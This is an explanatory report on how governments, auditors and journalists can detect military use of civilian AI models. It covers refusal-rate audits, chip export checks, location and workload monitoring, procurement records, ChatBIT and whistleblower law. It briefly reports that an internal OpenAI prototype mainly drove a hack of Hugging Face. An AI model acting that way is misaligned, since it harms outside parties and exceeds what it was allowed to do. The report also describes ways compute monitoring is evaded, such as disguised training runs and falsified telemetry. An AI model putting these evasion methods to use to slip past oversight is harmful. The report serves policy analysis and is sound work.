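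Comparing a model's refusal rate with its parent's is a good way to detect changes to refusals, but it can completely miss other military adaptation. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models. They also tested the company's EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b with further training on military material. It refused 96.7% of the prompts, against 97.0% for its civilian parent, so an auditor who compared the two rates would have seen no sign of the military training. The company then altered the model to refuse less, and the rate fell to 29.0%, a difference that a few dozen prompts would reveal.

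If the auditor finds a difference, it may have an ordinary cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months, and its results suggest that providers very often make changes without announcing them. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), the settings behind a service keep changing even when the provider thinks it is running the same model. An auditor should therefore also compare the public version with itself on different days, to learn how much variation is normal.

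Auditors would learn more from the comparison if they had access to the model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that further training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request, in ways that researchers can read. Training records would provide more direct evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of AI incidents to be able to run classifiers over training data. An auditor looking for military adaptation could use the same access to search for weapons manuals or aerial photographs of tanks.

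### Why ability does not reveal purpose

Testing what a model can do is the easiest part of a model audit and usually the least informative about military use. For example, an auditor who had a copy of the Dutch crop-survey model after the defence contractor retrained it, but no paperwork, could test it on photographs and learn that it finds vehicles parked under trees. A forestry agency looking for illegal loggers would want the same ability. If the model could also distinguish types of armoured vehicle, that would suggest military use more strongly, although journalists who study war photographs need to do this too.

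Translation and planning reveal even less. An intelligence unit or a hospital could use a model that translates phone calls from Arabic. A tank battalion or a chain of petrol stations could use one that schedules fuel deliveries, and the difference might appear only in the delivery addresses.

Tests of military knowledge do not reliably show whether a model has been adapted for military use. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reports that the model was trained on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. It matched or beat GPT-5, a general civilian model, on most of its developer's military tests. An auditor who treated a high score as a sign of military adaptation would therefore have suspected GPT-5 too. General tests also showed little trace of the military training. EdgeRunner 20B's scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and reasoning were not significantly lower than those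 of the civilian model it was built from, except on school mathematics at one setting.

### Auditing the right version

A thorough audit of the public version may still cover the wrong model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model that mainly drove the hack of Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Auditors who had tested only OpenAI's public products would never have encountered it.

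The same problem arises with a government version of a model. An audit of the public model can describe abilities that the two versions probably share and provide a baseline for comparison. It cannot show what further training the government version has had, which requests that version refuses or what military data it can reach. Six companies are due to hire auditors under the White House Accord, and those auditors could audit public models carefully without learning any of this.

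*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators still test versions of a model through an API. It recommends giving them access like an employee's to a company's systems, staff and documents, and counts the OpenAI investigation as one of two trials so far. In the other trial, one person from METR spent three weeks in March 2026 testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The heads of both companies have since committed to more such assessments.

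An evaluator who talks to engineers and sees training schedules could learn that a government version exists, which questioning the public version would not reveal. But Charnock and colleagues designed their proposal for companies' internal use of AI, not use by customers. An evaluator without a security clearance would probably also have no access to classified work.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. A report on a government version of a model should therefore identify the exact version the auditor examined, and the military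 would have to confirm that it was still using that one.

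## Tracing chips, data centres and cloud customers

An army that keeps auditors away from its AI model still needs chips to run it. Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so buying and running large numbers of them leaves records such as orders, shipments and electricity bills. From these records, a government may learn who bought the chips, where they are, who rents them and how heavily they are used, without seeing the model.

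Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, so the United States has the most power to track them. It wrote its rules mainly to keep the chips away from the armed forces of China and other rivals. The rules reveal little about the American military, which needs no export licence to buy chips at home.

| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
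| Export licences and end-use checks | Licence applications, shipping records, intelligence reports, site visits | Whether the declared buyer still has the goods and uses them as promised | In force |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Customers' names, headquarters and owners | Who rents the computing power | A condition of some chip licences since January; a November rule restricts large rentals to Chinese companies |
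| Chip location reporting | Response times to known servers, inspections or company statements | A chip's approximate location | In a bill before Congress |
| Workload classification | Power draw, temperature, memory use, data traffic | Whether a chip is probably training a model, running one or doing other work | Experimental |

### Export licences and end-use checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. It can check a buyer before shipment or visit afterwards. Before a later visit, specialists look for risky deliveries in shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. An officer then goes to the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. The result is "favorable", "unfavorable" or, if the officer could not finish the check, "unverified".

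The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. A small share were in China and Hong Kong. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the bureau selected 174 of the 1,786,369 imports from the United States to China and Hong Kong for a visit in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 10,000. That ratio understates the effort, because the total includes ordinary goods and the specialists choose the risky ones.

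The auditors' other findings are harder to excuse. Of 642 visits the bureau had approved over five years, 99 were still open in its system, and officers had never made 23 of them. In 13 cases with bad or inconclusive results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the bureau's watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. In a separate audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the bureau had no detailed procedures for end-use checks.

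Even a prompt visit starts with the buyer named in the paperwork, and relying on that name is the main source of error. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors are also examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

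An officer who does find the servers can count them, but cannot tell from the racks what they computed last month.

### Who rents the computing power

A customer can use a chip without possessing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre could therefore rent chips to customers in a country even if shipping those chips there required a licence.

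The bureau narrowed this gap with an interim final rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

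"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 based on its published speed, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading work across sites.

The rule is too new to tell whether it works. Intermediaries are likely to be its weak point, because a data centre may know which company signed the contract but not who that company's customers are. Anthropic had this problem when Moonshot forwarded other people's requests to Claude. The rule also depends on the customer's nationality rather than its purpose, so a Chinese hospital chain would need the licence as much as a Chinese missile laboratory would, while an American defence contractor would not need one.

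A different rule covers chips that Chinese companies buy outright. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider some of these sales case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule's conditions require the company that receives the chips to check its customers' identities and keep blacklisted parties from using the chips remotely. The US government is therefore relying on Chinese companies to turn away Chinese military customers.

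### Where a chip is

Location reporting could reveal that a chip has left its declared address without anyone having to visit. Modern AI chips hold a unique cryptographic key that lets them prove their identity. In the method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes, trusted servers in known places send a chip a message and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres is at most

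d ≤ 100t

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres to the north. Timing its replies to several servers narrows the area further.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because congestion or a roundabout cable route can delay a signal but can't make it arrive early. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, including Singapore and southern China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but of "relatively low precision", and expects it to take two to four years to deploy. Network timing may be too coarse near a border, where *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding satellite links.

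The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced chips. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By 9 December the House had included it in the final version of its annual defence bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass new export controls within days. Inspections, company statements or location signals could all satisfy the Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement would add little to what the export paperwork already contains.

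Confirming a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a chip at its declared address in Kuala Lumpur can run computations for a customer in another country.

### What a chip is doing

When a large model is being trained, thousands of chips run near full power for days or months, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes. At intervals many of them go idle together, and the whole site's consumption can fall towards 20–25% of its maximum within seconds, then recover just as fast. Power use varies more randomly when a model is answering users' requests.

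In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power and memory use, and sampled them once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to detect whether each chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

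In a data centre with 10,000 chips, none of them used for training, that error rate would produce about 300 false alarms. An inspector could still recognise a large training run, because thousands of neighbouring chips would trigger the alarm together, but a small job on eight chips could easily get lost among the false alarms. Accuracy also fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest jobs, which included training disguised in ways that were new to the classifier. The operator controls the software that reports the readings, so the method also needs hardware that stops the operator from falsifying them.

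An inspector can avoid that last problem by measuring the electricity directly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier separated training, ordinary AI service and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had seen the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule written for that case raised the figure to at least 98%.

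The disguise that was hard to detect used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This is also a common way to adapt an existing model and needs little computing power, so an army might use it without trying to hide anything. The experiment covered a single chip, and an inspector would need physical access to every chip being monitored.

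Metering power for the whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site with one dominant training run and a background of smaller ones, and compares it with the same site when ordinary service replaces the dominant run. This tests for the training of a large new model. The background includes fine-tuning in both cases, so fine-tuning an existing model for military use would be part of the noise.

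Electricity use could also help reveal an undeclared site. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them could draw 35 megawatts before any cooling, and the power company would notice a load of that size at a supposedly empty warehouse. A site with its own generators or inside a large factory would be harder to find. If sales records showed that dealers had delivered 60,000 chips to a country whose declared sites held 10,000, there would also be reason to look for the rest, perhaps through inspections under an international agreement.

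These measurements cannot show whether the user is a hospital or an army, because translating phone calls takes the same arithmetic and power for both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even the distinction between training a model and running it could become unreliable as models gain more of their ability from computing done while they answer.

### Privacy and commercial objections

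Chip owners have reason to dislike being monitored. A rival who knew when a company's chips were training could guess when its next model was due, and a cloud customer may not want a foreign government to know that it is a customer. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their readings contain no model weights, training data or code, which is true of readings taken once a second. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. How much monitoring reveals therefore depends on how often the inspector takes readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector lost little accuracy when they kept one sample in 256, so inspectors could agree to collect much less.

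The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objects that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The company already sells a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, which is harder because smugglers have a motive to interfere with the signal.

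Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also argued that sales to China keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. If tracking drove those customers to Chinese chips, the United States could no longer track them. Some lawmakers respond that the chips themselves could speed up Chinese weapons design and intelligence analysis, a risk that better tracking would not remove.

### Why small jobs escape

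Adapting an existing model takes too little computing for most of these instruments to detect. Training needs about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to run the model forwards and four to work backwards through it. Suppose an army trains a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model on 100 million tokens of military documents. The total is

6 × (2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>8</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

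A server with eight H200s, each running at a realistic 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, would finish the job in about an hour. The job requires about one eight-millionth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which California's disclosure law begins to apply.

The finished model needs even less equipment. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a desktop graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Rahman and Tajdari note that monitoring proposals generally leave out consumer hardware, and it would be hard to justify including every gaming computer. If an army downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, no cloud company checks its identity. The Dutch crop-survey model is smaller still, and the contractor could have retrained it to find armoured vehicles on a single desktop card.

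### A blacklisted university's H200s

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has close ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2001 and since 2019 has refused it export licences in most circumstances. The university nevertheless bought two Nvidia H200 chips from a little-known Chinese supplier in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000 (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*).

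The university also rented Nvidia chips through five contracts with Chinese companies that year. Under two of them, its cybersecurity school rented servers with eight H200s each for seven months to fine-tune models and train them by reinforcement learning. At the speed assumed above, one server could repeat the hour-long military adaptation several thousand times during the contract. Eight H200s are only about 1% of the November rule's threshold, so the rule would probably not cover a rental like this unless the data centre had many other customers from China or other embargoed countries.

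Baptista, a Reuters reporter, found the purchase in a procurement notice on the university's website while reviewing 26 procurement and corporate records. Nothing in the account suggests that an end-use check or a cloud company's identity check helped uncover it.

The evidence that the PLA itself used these chips is weaker. The university bought the two H200s for its management school, and fine-tuning in a cybersecurity school could serve civilian research. The procurement records contained little about where the suppliers got the chips or where the rented servers were. Other procurement documents reportedly name military units more directly. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a New York Times report that the PLA sought Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons and conduct cyberattacks.

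## Public records, leaks and whistleblowers

Baptista learned of the blacklisted university's H200 chips from a notice on the university's website. Much of what the public knows about military use of civilian AI comes from similar documents, which officials and researchers wrote for ordinary reasons such as buying equipment or publishing a paper. Most of the rest comes from people who saw the work and disclosed it.

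| Source | What creates it | Who can read it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information release | An agency's own paperwork, such as contracts | Anyone, once the agency releases it | Classified passages and companies' confidential information |
| Procurement notice | A military buyer seeking bids or announcing a winner | Anyone who can reach the website | Secret purchases, and often the purpose of open ones |
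| Research paper or patent | Researchers seeking credit or legal rights | Users of journals and patent databases | Whether anyone put the system into service |
| Leak | The internal work of a company or agency | Whoever receives it, and then the public if a journalist publishes it | Whatever the source could not copy, or might be identified by |
| Whistleblower report | An employee's account of suspected wrongdoing | The manager or authority that receives it | For the public, usually the whole report |

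### The Intercept's lawsuit

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and sue if the agency refuses or misses its deadline. Agencies may withhold classified information and companies' confidential business information. The Act applies only to agencies, so a requester can ask for the Pentagon's copy of a contract but not for a company's internal emails about it.

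In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI carries out multi-step tasks (CDAO 2025). The Intercept requested the signed contracts and sued to get them, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, covering the four contracts and later amendments.

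According to Biddle, all four contracts include an "information sharing" provision under which the Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on their models' performance and likely future abilities, and forecast the risks of their own products. They would also send engineers and policy experts to join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI.

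All four contracts describe refining the companies' models for areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military use of AI, told The Intercept that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also thought the contracts cast doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI say they set. The quoted clauses support her view that the companies work closely with the department, but they don't mention targeting or killing. "Autonomous systems" could mean a weapon, a supply drone or a program that defends a network. Of these, Anthropic's ban covered only the weapon.

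The later amendments added products to the Pentagon's purchases, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February 2026, the day of its agreement on classified networks, provides for company engineers to work inside the military. The Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations.

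That amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted completely. It may contain terms that OpenAI left out of its public account, such as whether its cleared staff can read what military users ask. The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts when it published.

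### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the released documents, a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, led to a dispute about whether it was a contract. It listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company had to deliver, and defined them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate page, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

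OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft. Its spokesman told The Intercept that the company had rejected the wording and "never agreed" to such a requirement, and that the department had agreed to remove it (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

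A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full account and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no firm date.

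OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since negotiators often exchange drafts under the final version's number. The signed page from 6 February is not conclusive, because it could refer to a P00003 with different wording. But the public has only the two parties' statements about what the final text says. The 27 February version has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted all of it. The Pentagon's spokesman said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract, which is a narrower denial than OpenAI's because it does not cover contracts that have since been replaced.

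Even if the clause was a draft, it shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses, though not how often the delivered model refuses. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that OpenAI says it is not supplying models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. A model could fit that description and still refuse very few military requests. An auditor with access to the model could measure its refusals without knowing which draft the parties signed.

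The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT. Readers may want to consider the lawsuit when judging how it framed the story, although the document came from the Pentagon.

### Requests that produce little

Other requesters have received less. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid more than $100,000 to a company that provides generative AI to other parts of the Pentagon. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that the records of this work were released as whole pages of redactions, and they confirmed little beyond the payment. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in April 2024 for records about the National Security Agency's use of AI, according to its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024). An intelligence agency can withhold far more than an office that buys software, because most of the agency's work is classified.

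A lawsuit can produce documents that officials have not volunteered to a member of Congress. In July 2026, US Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that his department had given Congress no details of the eight agreements for classified networks beyond the standard of "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. About two months later, The Intercept published parts of OpenAI's February amendment.

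So far, public records requests have produced contracts and payment records, but not records of use. The Pentagon's logs of prompts on its GenAI.mil portal are probably agency records, so someone could request a sample. Officials would have good grounds to redact many of the prompts, and reviewing tens of millions of them before release would take years. A narrow request, such as one for the number of prompts each command sent in one month, would have a better chance.

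### Contract notices from China's armed forces

The PLA publishes notices for many of its purchases so that companies will compete for them. These notices are the best public evidence about AI in China's armed forces, and researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, have studied them for years. For a 2021 report, they reviewed more than 66,000 procurement records from eight months of 2020, according to The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*. They identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private companies founded after 2010.

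McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They first searched for notices containing terms such as "machine translation" and "target recognition". They then classified each notice with both a longer keyword list and an OpenAI model, and a person decided cases where the two methods disagreed. They used the same model to extract the winners, bidders and prices, and checked some of its work by hand.

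The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts and sorted them by self-reported ownership. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not report state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But the state-owned companies won larger contracts, worth $242.9 million in total against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors. Northwestern Polytechnical University, the buyer of the H200s, won 33 contracts.

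The most successful nontraditional vendor was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts. It has close ties to iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition and translation. One contract was for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System", much like the service the invented intelligence unit uploaded its phone calls to. A reader cannot tell from the title whose speech the system would process.

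Many notices have deliberately vague titles. The university won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", and other titles refer to "a Certain Type of UAV" (a drone). About a quarter of the notices omit the price. A reader can often identify the supplier and the general kind of technology, but not the unit's mission or the model inside the product.

The study is better evidence of who supplies the PLA than of how the PLA uses civilian AI. It counts anything that "may involve" developing or deploying AI, including hardware and data collection, so it covers simulators and drones as well as language models. A company without declared state ownership may also do only military work. McFaul and colleagues warn that many of these companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state, and that leaving out classified purchases almost certainly makes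 the study's total too low.

Public records probably give a skewed sample of the PLA's purchases. A company that does well on an open contract can be invited to bid for work that the PLA does not advertise, so outsiders may see a supplier's first small contract and miss the later, more sensitive ones.

### Tenders and papers that name DeepSeek

Some procurement notices name the model the PLA wants. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from the preceding six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Reuters, in an article in the Taipei Times (2025), reported seeing a dozen PLA tenders that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen, but it could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen.

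CSET has since found the same pattern. In April 2026 the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reported that three years of notices included requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. It concluded that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercially available language models. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul studied thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found some for systems that would help commanders make decisions, including about targets.

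The number of notices is a poor guide to how much the PLA uses DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so even 100 notices naming DeepSeek would be only one in 45,000. That small share would not mean that the PLA rarely uses DeepSeek, because most of what an army buys has nothing to do with AI, and a unit that downloads an open-weight model for free has no reason to publish a tender. The notices show that some units wanted DeepSeek, which would be hard to learn in any other way, but they don't show how many units use it or whether the products worked.

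Military research papers contain more technical detail, but much of it concerns what a model could do. Cheung and Lau describe papers from China's National University of Defense Technology that recommend using DeepSeek in electronic warfare to combine data from radar, satellites and drones. Researchers at an army academy, however, wrote that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

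Researchers have reasons to make a fashionable Chinese model sound useful in such papers, and not all their figures are reliable. One paper put DeepSeek's size at about an eighth of GPT-4's, although OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop two of China's fighter jets, gave a better indication of actual use in 2025. He told a Chinese news service that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

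Patent applications have similar limits, because an applicant has to explain how an invention would work but need not have built it. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found PLA patents for using generative AI to process satellite images and write intelligence reports. It judged that the models involved "very likely" included some from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. One application, from a state-owned defence institute, proposed training a model on material from human spies and intercepted signals, but did not show that the institute had such a model.

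### ChatBIT and Meta's licence

The best-documented case of Chinese military researchers adapting an American model also came from a published paper. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool they had built from an early version of Meta's Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions, according to the Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024).

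The Decoder reported that the researchers trained the model further on 100,000 records of military conversations. Llama's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no logs to search because the researchers ran the model on their own computers. RSIS (2025), a commentary from a Singapore institute of international studies, notes that enforcing the ban "remains a challenge" once a model is public. Meta apparently learned of the tool as other outsiders did, from a paper the researchers chose to publish.

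Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant given China's heavy investment in its own AI. Mobile World Live's *Chinese researchers employ Meta AI Llama model* reports that Meta rejected the allegation that the chatbots had military applications. A Meta research executive told Reuters that 100,000 records is very little compared with what models are normally trained on.

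That comparison is accurate but incomplete, because adapting an existing model takes little data. Meta had better reason to doubt the tool's importance, because the researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Their paper therefore proves military adaptation but not military use. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would allow American national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

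### Whether China has restricted publication

China has made some records harder for foreigners to reach. In 2023 CNKI, its main academic database, suspended overseas access to some theses, conference papers and statistics. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that American think-tank studies based on open Chinese sources had helped prompt Beijing to limit foreign access to data. When researchers publish their sources, others can check the findings, but officials can also see which records to hide.

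The military notices have continued. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth. Cheung and Lau used notices from 2025, and the university's notice about its H200s dates from October 2026. The CSET data lacks some contracts from January to April 2023, but this does not show that the PLA withheld them. A fall in the count would also be hard to interpret, because the PLA might be buying less AI or might have started to buy it in secret.

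### Which employees may tell whom

Documents seldom describe how soldiers or analysts used a model. An employee may know, but can lose their job or go to prison for telling the wrong person. Four sets of rules matter most here, and one is still a proposal.

| Law | Who is protected | Whom they may tell | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of the largest developers who work on critical safety risks | Certain colleagues and managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 |
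| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and former staff | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Breaches of listed EU laws |
| US law on defence contractors | Employees of the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors | Members of Congress, inspectors, contract officials, company investigators | Illegality, gross waste or serious danger connected with a contract |
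| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers, security lapses |

SB 53 would probably not protect an engineer who manages a defence account at a large Californian developer and learns that an agency is using the company's model to track Americans' phones. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Phone tracking is also not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so the law would not cover a report about it.

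A colleague on the safety team might have more to report. If the company had substantially modified one of its largest models for the agency without publishing a report on the new version, it could have breached SB 53, and the law would protect the colleague for telling the attorney general. California's older whistleblower law is broader in that it protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of state or federal law, so the engineer could use it if the tracking seemed illegal.

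In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office accepts anonymous reports. But the Act excludes purely military systems, so an employee of the Dutch crop-survey company who discovered the army's copy would have no breach of the Act to report. The directive also covers breaches of data protection law, so a worker at a Dutch data centre who suspected that a customer was unlawfully storing civilians' phone calls might be able to report it to the Dutch regulator.

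Unusually, the directive sometimes protects a person who goes to the press. The person must normally have told a public authority first and waited three months, or six in some cases, without seeing appropriate action. Exceptions apply when the public is in imminent danger or an authority might be colluding with the offender. The American laws listed above do not protect disclosures to journalists.

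Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would help the Californian engineer more than SB 53 does, because it is not limited to safety staff or to catastrophic harm. An employee could report a danger to national security or any violation of federal law connected with AI. Either would be hard to show if the agency had a legal opinion approving the tracking. The bill would not protect someone whose only complaint was that the military had used a civilian product without telling the public, because such use is normally legal.

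### What classification changes

Secrecy law limits whom an employee may tell. Giving classified communications intelligence to someone who isn't authorized to receive it is a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. If the phone tracking is classified, the engineer cannot describe it to California's attorney general, who would not normally have the necessary clearance. The engineer may not even be able to explain the problem to the company's lawyers.

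The defence contractor law still lets an employee go to an inspector general or a member of Congress, but only through a secure channel and to a recipient with the right clearance. Contractors' work for intelligence agencies falls under a different law with a shorter list of recipients. The EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in force.

The same secrecy can keep a lawful report from reaching the provider. If the engineer tells an inspector general, the inspector may investigate and stop the tracking without telling the provider that someone misused its model. This may be the right result for the people whose phones the agency was tracking, but the provider would keep selling its service without knowing that its terms had failed to prevent the misuse.

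### Company channels and retaliation

SB 53 requires the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation, and tell its officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter. This channel is of little use when senior managers already know about a military use and approve of it.

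Companies have sometimes used contracts to discourage disclosure. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking the shares they had already earned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. SB 53 now prohibits developers from enforcing agreements that stop covered employees from making protected reports. The federal proposal would prevent companies from making employees sign away its protections.

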